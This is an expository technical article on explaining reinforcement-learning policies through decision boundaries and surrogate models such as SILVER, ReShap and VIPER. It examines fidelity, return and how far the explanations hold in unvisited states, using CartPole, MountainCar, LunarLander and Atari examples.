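# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies by their decision boundaries, and whether the explanations hold in unseen states

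## Policies, decision boundaries and the states an explanation is built from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation as a list of features $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, such as positions and speeds. The agent takes an action, then receives a new state and a numerical reward from the environment. Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a function giving the reward. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps each state to an action.

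The goal of training is a policy with a high return, which is the total reward collected in an episode (one run of the task from start to end). Many algorithms weight later rewards less and define the return from step $t$ as $G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain total.

A trained policy is usually a neural network, and a person cannot tell what the agent will do by reading its weights. One family of explanation methods instead describes the policy by its decision boundaries, the places in the state space where the chosen action changes. The description may be a formula, a decision tree or a list of nearby states in which the agent would act differently. Most of these descriptions are based on states the agent visited while running, and researchers disagree about how reliable they are for other states.

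### Decision regions and boundaries

With a finite set of actions, a policy typically gives each action a score and takes the highest. In a deep Q-network (DQN), as Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the network outputs a Q-value for every action at once, an estimate of the return that would follow from taking it. Two other common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), train networks that output a probability for each action, and an agent that always takes the likeliest action fits the same pattern. If $f_a(s)$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$, then

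$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} f_a(s).$$

A decision region is a set of states in which the policy chooses the same action. The decision boundary between actions $i$ and $j$ is the set of states where their scores tie and no other score is higher:

$$B_{ij} = \{\, s : f_i(s) = f_j(s) \ge f_k(s) \text{ for every other action } k \,\}.$$

The inequality excludes ties between actions the agent would not take. If three actions score 2, 2 and 5, the first two tie, but the agent takes the third, and a slight change of state will not make it switch between the first two. With only two actions, the inequality is unnecessary and the boundary is where $f_1(s) - f_0(s) = 0$. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) express the same idea in probabilities, with the policy equally likely to select either action at a boundary point.

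In a space of $n$ features, the boundary is normally a surface of $n-1$ dimensions. With two features it is a curve, which is easy to plot, but with four it is a three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space, and people need some kind of summary to understand it.

### CartPole and its limits

CartPole is the usual small example. A pole is hinged upright on a cart that runs along a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of test environments, lists four features: the cart's position $x$, its velocity $\dot{x}$, the pole's angle from the vertical $\theta$, and the pole's angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps the episode lasts,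 up to 500.

Suppose the agent follows a hand-written rule, pushing right whenever $\theta + \dot{\theta} > 0$ and left otherwise. The boundary is the set of states where $\theta + \dot{\theta} = 0$. If the pole leans right by 0.1 radians but is swinging back at 0.3 radians per second, the sum is $-0.2$, so the agent pushes left. This rule does not depend on cart position or cart velocity. A trained network's boundary can depend on all four features and can be curved.

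An episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, when the pole leans by more than 0.2095 radians (12 degrees), or after 500 steps. The declared observation space extends to 4.8 units and about 0.418 radians (24 degrees) on either side, with no bound on either velocity, but Farama Foundation notes that these ranges do not describe an unterminated episode. The termination limits for position and angle are half the declared ones, so in that plane the agent can act in only a quarter of the declared area. A network will return an action for a pole leaning at 0.3 radians, but the agent never has to choose one there in an ordinary episode because the episode has already ended.

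The agent also visits the permitted quarter unevenly. Each episode starts with all four features drawn at random between $-0.05$ and $0.05$, and a good policy keeps the pole close to upright from then on. A poor policy more often reaches states where the pole leans steeply, shortly before it fails. The visited states (the states a policy reaches when it runs, weighted by how often it reaches them) therefore depend on the policy as well as the task. For their CartPole experiments, Li and colleagues sampled states from 100 trajectories per training algorithm, which gives at most 50,000 states per algorithm, many of them close together in time.

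*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the state space more finely, into three kinds of state. On-policy states are those the agent meets, with more than some small probability, when it follows its own policy from a normal start. Off-policy states are those it does not meet in this way but some other policy would reach. Unreachable states are those no policy reaches from a normal start, although the environment's rules still determine what would happen in them. In CartPole, an upright pole on a cart far to the right may be off-policy for an agent that stays near the centre, while a pole at 0.35 radians is unreachable. A researcher can shift these divisions slightly because Gymnasium accepts wider bounds for the random starting state, but the limits that end an episode do not change.

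### Explanations, surrogates and fidelity

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) distinguishes intrinsically interpretable methods, which replace an opaque model with a more understandable one such as a decision tree, from post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training and can therefore be wrong about what the policy does. If the agent instead learns a small tree directly and acts on it, the tree is the policy, so it describes the agent's choice correctly in every state, familiar or not, even if the choice is a bad one.

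Some post-hoc explanations are local, meaning they concern one decision. A Shapley calculation, borrowed from cooperative game theory, assigns each feature of a state a share of the policy's output. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the state that would change the action. Other explanations are global and describe the policy as a whole, often through a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 34 that build a surrogate of the policy. Half of those use decision trees and only two use an equation.

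A surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ is useful as an explanation only if it makes the same choices as the policy. The standard check is fidelity, the share of tested states in which the two choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give a formula for it that they credit to Li's group. With $D$ for the set of tested states, it reads

$$F_D(\hat{\pi}, \pi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

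where the term in the sum is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they do not. (Cheng's survey uses the word differently, for how far an agent's performance changes after researchers disturb the inputs that an explanation marks as important.)

The subscript $D$ matters because fidelity depends on the set of states used to measure it. For example, a hypothetical CartPole surrogate might match the policy whenever the pole is within 0.05 radians of upright and never match it otherwise. If 98% of visited states fall inside that band, the surrogate's fidelity is 98% on visited states, about 24% ($0.05/0.2095$) on angles drawn uniformly from the range in which the agent can act, and about 12% on angles drawn uniformly from the whole declared range.

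In experiments by Qian and colleagues, one agent came close to the extreme case. Trained with A2C on the maze game MsPacman, it took the same action throughout the recorded episodes. Every surrogate matched it trivially, and the researchers set the result aside as uninformative. The game offers nine actions, so the network may well have decision boundaries somewhere, but the recorded states contained none, so no surrogate fitted to them could have found one.

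High fidelity on visited states does not guarantee a high return either. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the same team fitted three surrogates to a DQN policy. Linear regression, which computes one number and rounds it to the nearest action, earned $-1471.0\%$ of the policy's return. A decision tree agreed with the policy on 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which computes a linear score for each action, agreed on only 73.0% but earned 198.4%. Part of the reason is presumably that fidelity counts every state equally, while a wrong thrust near the ground can ruin the whole landing. A surrogate in control of the lander may also steer it into states unlike those the original policy visited. Qian and colleagues take return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. That is sensible for choosing a replacement controller, but less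 so for explaining the original network, because the surrogate that doubles the return still chooses a different action from the network in 27% of the tested states.

### Four ways to extend a state space

An explanation's sampled range is the part of the state space that its data came from. An extended state space contains states outside that range, and there are several ways to construct one. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws some of the distinctions between them for whole tasks, which vary in settings such as friction or level layout. The same distinctions apply to single states if features replace settings.

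The simplest extension is to a wider range of values for the existing features, such as a pole angle of 0.3 radians or a cart position of 4 units, which the survey calls extrapolation. A formula over the four CartPole features and the network both still give an action there, but the way the formula was fitted does not ensure that the two actions agree.

Unvisited combinations of familiar values are harder to notice. The agent may have met a cart at 2 units and, in other episodes, a pole swinging fast to the left, but never both at once. Checking each feature separately would not detect that the combination is new. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation and points out that if two factors always vary together during training, a policy cannot learn that they can vary independently. Surrogates have the same problem. Suppose that in every sampled state the pole happens to be swinging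 back at exactly twice its angle, so that $\dot{\theta} = -2\theta$. Then $\theta + \dot{\theta} = -\theta$, and the rule "push right if $\theta + \dot{\theta} > 0$" agrees on the entire sample with the rule "push right if $\theta < 0$". For a pole leaning right at 0.1 radians and standing still, the first rule pushes right and the second pushes left. Correlations in real samples are less exact, but strong ones leave a fitted formula nearly as undetermined.

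Larger instances of a task have more of the same elements, such as grid cells or opponents. The survey treats the number of entities as an ordered factor, so one can train on small numbers and test on larger ones. The effect on an explanation depends on how the state encodes the task. If the state holds a vehicle's coordinates, a bigger grid widens their range. If every opponent has its own features, an extra opponent adds features to the state. If the state is an image, the number of pixels stays the same but their arrangement is new.

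A formula over the old features has no term for a new one. If a wind starts to blow on the cart and the agent cannot sense it, the policy is still the same function of the same four features. The formula stays accurate wherever it was before, although the wind will carry the agent into different states. If the agent does receive wind speed as a fifth input, it needs a new network, which may push left in calm air and right in a gale with the other four features unchanged. The old formula gives the same answer in both cases. Strictly, it is undefined on the new input space, and repairing it requires examining the new policy.

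### The question and four views of it

In an unfamiliar state, the policy may choose a bad action, and the explanation may be wrong about which action the policy chooses. Either can happen without the other. For example, a formula might correctly predict that an agent will do something disastrous. The question here is mainly about the second failure, and whether people can still use a description of a policy's decision boundaries to predict what the policy will do in states outside the sampled range.

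Li and colleagues, who developed SILVER, argue that a compact, readable global rule lets users reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour, which credits for single states do not.

On a narrower view, an explanation should cover only the states the policy visits. This view fits how Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values.

A third approach is to query the policy itself across the whole state space. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this with an exact search through hypothetical states that the agent might never reach.

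Sceptics argue that an explanation's agreement with a policy in visited states does not establish how the policy behaves elsewhere. They can cite *Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on generalisation, which warns that an agent that acts correctly in every reachable state can still be "arbitrarily bad" in tasks with unreachable states.

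## The case for a readable substitute: boundaries fitted from Shapley values

A list of feature credits gives a person little help in predicting what an agent will do next. The credits for one CartPole state might show that the pole's angular velocity accounted for most of the decision to push right. A moment later, the angular velocity is different and the old credits no longer apply. To calculate new ones, the person has to run the policy on the new state, which already shows them the action.

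Li and colleagues build their case on this weakness. They accept that credits can build users' trust if they match human intuition in enough states, but argue that credits do not let anyone reproduce the agent's behaviour, while a short boundary formula does. Someone with the formula and a pocket calculator can work out an action for any state, including states the agent has never been in. They can also compare two agents by their coefficients, or notice that a coefficient has the wrong sign.

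That is a good argument for wanting a formula, but any particular formula may still describe the network badly. SILVER (Shapley value-based Interpretable poLicy Via Explanation Regression) derives its formula indirectly, from the same local credits that it is meant to improve on. In the SILVER paper, the "generalization ability" of Shapley values means that features contributing equally to a decision receive equal credits, which has nothing to do with unseen states.

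### Credits for a single state

The Shapley value divides what a team earns among its players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and $v(C)$ the value that a coalition $C$ would produce on its own. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \bigl[v(P_\sigma \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\sigma)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\sigma$ in which the players could join, and $P_\sigma$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in that order. The term in square brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining them. A Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all orders.

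For a policy, the players are the state's features and the value is the policy's output. The difficulty is that a network cannot run on half a state. Li and colleagues, following Beechey and colleagues, fill in the missing features by averaging over visited states:

$$v^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s').$$

Here $s_C$ is the known part of the state, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state $s'$, given $s_C$. For a policy that outputs probabilities, $\pi(a \mid s')$ replaces $\pi(s')$. The credits therefore depend on both the states the agent visits and the actions it takes in them.

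Suppose, as an invented example with two features, that an agent pushes right (action 1) only if the pole both leans right and swings right, and otherwise pushes left (action 0). Suppose also that it meets the four combinations of lean and swing equally often. With no information about the state, the average action is $1/4$. Knowing that the pole leans right raises the average to $1/2$, and knowing that it also swings right raises it to 1. The lean adds $1/4$ when it comes first and $1/2$ when it comes second, so its credit is the average of the two, $3/8$. The same calculation gives the other rows.

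| Lean | Swing | Action | Credit to lean | Credit to swing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| right | left | 0 | 1/8 | −3/8 | −1/4 |
| left | right | 0 | −3/8 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| left | left | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/4 |

In each row the credits sum to the action minus the average action of $1/4$. Shapley values always have this property, called efficiency.

### From credits to a boundary

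SILVER starts with a trained policy and a sample of the states it visits. For each sampled state, it calculates the Shapley vector $\Phi_s = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$, which lists each feature's credit. It then clusters the vectors with k-means, a standard algorithm that looks for the $k$ groups with the smallest total squared distance between each point and its group's mean. SILVER sets $k$ to the number of actions so that, ideally, each group corresponds to one action. This works in the invented example, where the best split into two groups puts the first row on its own and the other three rows together.

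The next step looks for boundary points between each pair of groups. With $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ for the two group means, Li and colleagues define a boundary point as

$$X_{ij} = \arg\min_X \left( \|X-\mu_i\|^2 - \|X-\mu_j\|^2 \right).$$

Minimizing this expression as written gives the wrong points. It is smallest for the vector deepest inside group $i$, and if $X$ can be any vector, it has no minimum. The intended expression is presumably the absolute value of the difference, which is zero for a vector equally far from both means.

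A boundary point in the space of Shapley vectors is no use to a reader, so SILVER converts it back into a state. It stores every sampled state with its Shapley vector and looks up the state that belongs to the chosen vector. All the boundary states therefore come from the sample, and the method cannot find a boundary in a part of the state space that the agent did not visit.

Finally, a linear regression through the boundary states gives the formula. The published algorithm yields one boundary point per pair of actions, which means only one point for CartPole, and many planes pass through a single point. The paper refers to boundary points in the plural and marks them in its plots, so the implementation presumably kept a number of near-ties. In all three of the paper's CartPole formulas, the coefficient of the angular velocity is exactly $-1$, as would be expected if angular velocity was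 regressed on the other three features and then moved to the other side of the equation.

SILVER fits its boundary formula with linear regression, which can only return a flat boundary. Linear regression is a predefined interpretable structure, although Li and colleagues present SILVER as free of such structures. If the network's boundary curves, the formula will at best approximate it in the region where the boundary states lie.

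### The CartPole formulas

For the agent trained with DQN, the published boundary is

$$f_{01} = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018,$$

and the rule is to push left if $f_{01} > 0$ and right otherwise. Take a cart 0.1 units right of centre and moving right at 0.2 units per second, with a pole that leans right by 0.03 radians and swings back at 0.1 radians per second. Then

$$f_{01} = -0.05 - 0.1374 - 0.0327 + 0.1 - 0.018 = -0.1381,$$

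so the action is a push to the right. The simple rule from the previous section, push right if $\theta + \dot{\theta} > 0$, gives the opposite answer here, since $0.03 - 0.1$ is negative. The difference comes from the cart terms, and they make physical sense. To bring the cart back towards the centre, a controller first has to push it further out, so that the pole tips inwards and the cart can follow it. The formula also shows how close the decision was. With everything else unchanged, the action flips to left once the pole swings left faster than about 0.238 radians per second. A list of credits for this state would not contain that number.

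The formulas for the other two agents are

$$\text{PPO:}\quad f_{01} = -0.193x - 0.523\dot{x} - \theta - \dot{\theta} + 0.0014,$$
$$\text{A2C:}\quad f_{01} = -0.4875x - 0.9811\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta}.$$

All three agree on the state above but disagree on others, which we can look for by comparing their coefficients. PPO's formula gives cart position less than half the weight that DQN's does. For a stationary cart 1 unit right of centre, with an upright pole swinging left at 0.3 radians per second, DQN's formula gives $-0.218$ (push right) and PPO's gives about $0.108$ (push left). Readable policies are meant to allow this kind of comparison, provided both formulas are faithful.

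There is little evidence that the formulas are faithful to the original networks. After fitting the formulas, Li and colleagues ran each formula and each network for 10 episodes. All three formulas earned the maximum return of 500, but any controller that keeps the pole up will do the same. The DQN and PPO formulas earned the same score even though they disagree about the state in the last paragraph, so the score cannot show which formula belongs to which network. The paper does not report fidelity, which would have been a more direct check.

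In a later comparison, Qian and colleagues trained new CartPole agents, collected 200 episodes from each, and tested SILVER's formulas against their own over 100 episodes. The two sets performed comparably. Qian and colleagues seem to have reused SILVER's original formulas, because the ones they list match the originals to the last digit, which would be unlikely if they had been refitted to the new networks. If so, this comparison also shows formulas fitted to different networks performing about equally well despite very different coefficients. In the new PPO formula, the pole's angle has about 6.5 times the weight of its angular velocity, while in SILVER's the two have equal weight.

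Outside the sample, the formula continues as a flat plane, whatever the network does. When the cart is at 2.3 units, close to the limit of 2.4, and all other variables are zero, DQN's formula gives $-1.168$, which means a push to the right, towards the edge. A good agent stays near the centre, so it would seldom reach this state. The network may also push right there, but ten successful episodes are no evidence that it does.

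### The proof of "Property 1"

Li and colleagues support the method with a theoretical result they call Property 1. They state that, for a deterministic policy with a fixed distribution of visited states, a unique boundary surface exists in the space of Shapley vectors. This surface separates the vectors of different actions and lies at a constant distance from all of them.

The proof starts from efficiency. With $\bar{a}$ for the average action number,

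$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = \pi(s) - \bar{a}.$$

Every state in which the policy chooses action $a$ therefore has a Shapley vector on the plane where the credits sum to $a - \bar{a}$. Two actions $a_i$ and $a_j$ give two parallel planes, and the plane halfway between them is

$$\sum_k v_k = \frac{a_i + a_j}{2} - \bar{a}.$$

The paper instead gives

$$\sum_k v_k = \bar{a} + \frac{\Delta a}{2}, \qquad \Delta a = |a_i - a_j|.$$

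For CartPole's actions 0 and 1, the halfway plane is at $\tfrac12 - \bar{a}$ and the published plane is at $\tfrac12 + \bar{a}$. They coincide only if $\bar{a} = 0$, in which case the agent never pushes right and has no boundary. For an agent that pushes left and right equally often, $\bar{a} = \tfrac12$. Each of its vectors sums to $-\tfrac12$ or $+\tfrac12$, so a plane at 0 separates them, but the published plane is at 1, with every vector on the same side. In the invented example above, where $\bar{a} = \tfrac14$, the published plane is at $\tfrac34$ and passes through the vector of the state in which the agent pushes right.

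This is a slip in algebra, and changing the formula repairs it. With the correct plane, the distance from every vector is $\Delta a / (2\sqrt{n})$, on one side or the other. For CartPole's four features that comes to 0.25. (A smaller slip is that the proof writes $\bar{a}$ as a plain average over all states, although the distribution of visits is what defines it. The two averages differ unless the agent visits every state equally often.)

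The repaired property does not add much, though. It classifies a state by the sum of its credits, which is the action number minus a constant. Calculating the credits already requires the policy's action, since $v^\pi(N) = \pi(s)$, so the property only recovers from the Shapley vector the action used to compute it. It does not locate the border between left and right in terms of position, speed and angle, which is what a user wants to know.

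It also undermines the search for boundary points, because the method can't identify the nearest vectors when all of them are equally far from the boundary. In the invented example, the absolute difference in squared distances is $\tfrac12$ for all four vectors. With real data, the two group means will rarely line up so neatly, and some vectors will be closer to the fitted boundary than others, but the property gives no reason to think that those vectors belong to states near the policy's real boundary.

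The property also doesn't guarantee that k-means will separate the vectors by action, because k-means uses every coordinate and the property concerns only the sum of the coordinates. In the invented example, the two middle rows share an action, but the distance between their vectors equals the distance between the two planes.

The problem is less serious for a policy that outputs probabilities. The credits then sum to the probability of pushing right minus its average, and this sum changes gradually with the state. A state where the probability is one half lies on the halfway plane. For DQN, one could apply the Shapley calculation to the difference between the two Q-values, which is zero at the boundary. But in both cases, one can already find the sampled states closest to the boundary from the network's output, without credits or clusters.

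With three actions numbered 0, 1 and 2, even the repaired plane fails. The plane halfway between actions 0 and 2 is at $1 - \bar{a}$, where all the vectors for action 1 lie. The result depends on how the actions are numbered, and the same problem recurs in the attempts to extend SILVER.

### The MountainCar formulas

MountainCar is another small Gymnasium task. A car starts near the bottom of a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so the agent must rock back and forth to build speed. The state has two features, position $x$ (from $-1.2$ to $0.6$) and velocity $\dot{x}$ (from $-0.07$ to $0.07$), and each step gives a reward of $-1$. Li and colleagues describe two actions, accelerating left and accelerating right, although the standard environment also has a third, not accelerating. Their decision rule is the same as before, left if $f_{01} > 0$ and right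 otherwise.

Because the formulas are so short, anyone can check them against the legal ranges.

| Agent | Published $f_{01}$ | Velocity at the boundary for legal positions | Largest $f_{01}$ in the legal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | $0.013x - \dot{x} + 0.0033$ | −0.0123 to 0.0111 | 0.0811 |
| PPO | $0.35x - \dot{x} - 0.3$ | −0.72 to −0.09 | −0.02 |
| A2C | $0.003x - \dot{x} - 0.12$ | −0.1236 to −0.1182 | −0.0482 |

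DQN's formula is sensible because it accelerates the car roughly in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed. The PPO and A2C boundaries lie entirely outside the legal range. For both, $f_{01}$ is negative in every possible state, so the rule always accelerates right. A car that starts at rest near the bottom does not reach the goal under this rule.

Yet Li and colleagues report that the formulas derived from PPO and A2C earned more than the original networks, while DQN's did slightly worse. They cannot have run the formulas as published on raw positions and velocities. The most likely explanation is that they rescaled the inputs. Training code for PPO and A2C often rescales each feature by its mean and standard deviation, and in those units a boundary such as $0.35x - 0.3$ could easily pass through the middle of the data. However, the paper doesn't mention scaling. Neither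 does Li's project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, which repeats the PPO formula as an example of an equation that enables "human validation". This arithmetic applies only to the formulas in that paper and on the project page, not to the journal version the group published later.

In a sense the check supports the case for readable policies, because it takes a minute with a two-variable formula and would be much harder with a network. But a user who trusted the published PPO formula would predict the wrong action whenever that agent accelerates left, and could not have detected the error from the reported returns.

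The researchers also found that the formulas' returns in MountainCar varied less between episodes than the networks' did, with 23% lower variance according to the project page. Steadier returns are an advantage in a controller, but they also mean that the formulas must be acting differently from the networks they are supposed to explain.

### Taking the labels from the policy

SILVER infers which action belongs to which region from the geometry of the clusters. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, argue that this works for two actions but fails for many, because one state may lie near several clusters. They still find boundary points and look up the stored states, but they label each state by running the policy on it and recording the chosen action. They then fit decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression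 to the labelled states.

The method was tested on Atari games, where the input is a stack of screen images. A convolutional network first reduces the images to 16 numbers, which serve as the features. MsPacman has nine actions, so k-means forms nine clusters, and one boundary point for each pair of clusters gives 36 points. A game with 18 actions would have 153.

The labels are now correct by construction, but there are very few of them. A logistic regression with 16 features and nine actions has 153 coefficients and intercepts to estimate from 36 examples. The researchers collected 1,000 episodes per algorithm, so they had far more data than they used. The number of clusters is also a problem, because k-means returns the specified number even if the policy uses fewer actions. A MsPacman agent that Qian and colleagues later trained with PPO used only four of the nine actions. For such an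 agent, at most six of the 36 pairs could correspond to a real border.

*ReShap*, the successor by Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary points and trains the surrogate by ordinary imitation. The program runs the policy for 1,000 episodes, records every visited state with the action taken, and fits the surrogate to all of these pairs. One MsPacman run produced 173,506 pairs. The researchers still calculate Shapley values to show which features matter, but they do not use them to choose the training states or fit the surrogate.

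Sampling all visited states improves the fit where the agent spends its time, but most of those states are routine, and a surrogate can match the policy in most of them while putting the boundary in the wrong place. Boundary points, if they could be found reliably, would concentrate the data where the policy's chosen action changes. Like SILVER, ReShap has no data from outside the visited states. The ReShap paper describes its training data as covering "the state region the agent actually encounters".

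### Returns and fidelity

The table below shows the return of ReShap's surrogates as a percentage of the original policy's return. It leaves out the A2C agents on the two Atari games because each repeated a single action throughout.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
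| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on the Atari games, but no surrogate was consistently good on LunarLander. The most extreme percentages come from DQN, which Qian and colleagues count among the weaker agents there. Its low return is the denominator of every ratio in its row, which inflates them all.

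The DQN tree earned far less reward than logistic regression even though it matched the network more often. It agreed with the network 78% of the time, but it has to act many times per landing. If disagreements were independent, the chance of matching the network ten times in a row would be $0.78^{10}$, or about 8%.

Logistic regression disagreed with the network even more often and still doubled the return, so many of those disagreements must have been improvements. The surrogate leaves out some of the network's mistakes, so a person who relied on it would expect better landings than the network delivers.

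### Why regression on action numbers fails

Linear regression did badly in almost every row because of how the actions are numbered. In LunarLander, 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right engine. The regression predicts a single number and rounds it to the nearest action, so it treats the right engine as three times the left one.

Qian and colleagues give the formula for their PPO agent:

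$$f = 1.81 - 0.0252x - 0.575y - 0.676v_x - 2.69v_y + 1.12\theta + 4.57\omega - 0.536c_L - 1.12c_R,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the lander's position, $v_x$ and $v_y$ its velocity, $\theta$ its angle, $\omega$ its angular velocity, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ are 1 if the left or right leg touches the ground. In one of their example states the result is 2.02, so the surrogate fires the main engine. Now change only the angular velocity, which is 0.013 in that state. At $\omega = -0.25$ the formula gives about 0.82, and the surrogate switches to the left engine. At $\omega = -0.45$ it gives about $-0.10$, which rounds to 0, and the surrogate does nothing. The lander is spinning faster, and the surrogate has stopped correcting the spin because "do nothing" happens to come next in the list.

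The decision regions of such a surrogate are parallel bands, ordered by action number. The region for the left engine can never touch the region for the right engine, because the region for the main engine always lies between them. Renumbering the actions would change the surrogate, even though the policy stayed the same. With RoadRunner's 18 actions, the return fell to about zero. With only two actions, there is a single border and the numbering makes no difference, which is why linear regression could succeed in CartPole.

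Logistic regression avoids the numbering by calculating a separate linear score for each action and taking the highest, so any two actions can share a border. The policy itself has the same form, $\arg\max_a f_a(s)$, but the network's scores are nonlinear. In another of the PPO examples, the surrogate's scores translate into probabilities of 3% for doing nothing, 38% for the left engine, 28% for the main engine and 31% for the right engine, so it narrowly chooses the left engine.

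### What the readers of these surrogates understood

The two later papers include human studies to test whether people can read the surrogates. The LunarLander surrogates at least use physical quantities. The top of the PPO agent's tree checks whether the vertical velocity is at most $-0.05$, then whether the angular velocity is at most 0.02, then whether the vertical velocity is at most $-0.1$. If all three conditions hold, the tree fires the main engine.

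The Atari trees have the same structure, but nobody can say what their features mean. In MsPacman, one path through the PPO agent's tree tests whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81, whether feature 7 is at most 1.97 and whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends in action 7. Of the 76,141 recorded states that follow this path, 75,899 had that action, so the path predicts extremely well within the sample. But a person watching the game cannot tell what feature 13 is, which Qian and colleagues list as a limitation. They also print their trees only to a depth of three, for legibility, whereas the returns in the table came from the full, unpruned trees, so the printed tree is a simpler surrogate than the one that performed well.

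Their study had 50 participants and used MsPacman. Each participant received a decision tree and feature values for four states, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and a trust rating from 1 to 5. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output.

The questions seem to fit a tree that Qian and Zhao published earlier better than the tree in the same paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the paper's tree first splits on feature 13. The earlier tree splits on features 12, 4 and 2 at values such as 14,173, and the values in the second question lead through three comparisons in it to action 7. So the ratings may concern a surrogate fitted to a few dozen boundary points instead of one fitted to all visited states.

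Whichever tree was used, participants had to follow it. Qian and Zhao's own study also asked participants to infer an action from the surrogate in front of them. Such a test can show that people can apply threshold rules to numbers. Neither study asked participants to predict the network's action in a state outside the recorded episodes. Someone could answer all four questions correctly and still be wrong about the agent wherever the tree and the network disagree.

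## The case for a readable substitute: trees and other partitions of the state space

While a boundary formula describes the surface where the action changes, a partition describes the regions on either side of it, usually as a list of conditions with an action for each. For example, the rule "push right if the pole is swinging right, otherwise push left" divides CartPole into two regions. A person can read such a list and a computer can check it. If the list also performs well, engineers can replace the network with it.

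*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents an early system that lets robots describe their policies to human co-workers and answer questions about them in English. The robots' controllers ranged from hand-written conditional logic to deep reinforcement learning. If someone asks when the robot takes an action, the system finds the states where it does so and describes them with yes-or-no features. The answers can become very long because they include every condition that leads to the action. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, tried this kind of text on ten computer science students, who gave up on some of the explanations. All ten preferred diagrams of rules taken from a decision tree. The students rated how well they understood the explanations but did not have to predict what the agent would do.

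### How VIPER builds a tree

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. The simplest way to get a tree from a network is to record the network's episodes and fit the tree to them, as ReShap does. But the fitted tree will make some mistakes, which can lead it into states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no training examples. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by putting the imitator, here the tree, in control and recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.

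VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapts DAgger to trees:

1. Run the network for some episodes and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states where a wrong action is costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Run the new tree for some episodes. Label every state it reaches with the network's action there, and add these pairs to the records.
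4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best tree.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if the network stays in control and the second term is the expected return after the worst available action. If the worst action would cost 80 points in one state and 1 point in another, VIPER draws the first state 80 times as often. Some networks output probabilities and have no Q-values, in which case the logarithm of each action's probability takes their place.

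Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with a small corridor task. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end, for a reward of $T$. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing because it misses that turn. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy in every state but the last, yet reaches a different exit worth almost $T$. The first imitator has higher fidelity, but the second ranks higher on the weighted cost. The LunarLander surrogates in the previous section showed the same conflict between fidelity and return.

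The researchers also prove a limit on how much return an imitator with a convex loss can lose relative to its teacher. Decision trees do not have a convex loss, so the proof does not cover them and VIPER is a heuristic.

VIPER's weights are better suited to control than to explanation. With a Q-network and two actions, a state's weight is the gap between the two Q-values, which is zero on the decision boundary. VIPER therefore samples states near the boundary least often. If the tree's boundary is slightly off, the return drops only a little, but a reader who relies on the tree will predict the wrong action in states between the tree's boundary and the policy's.

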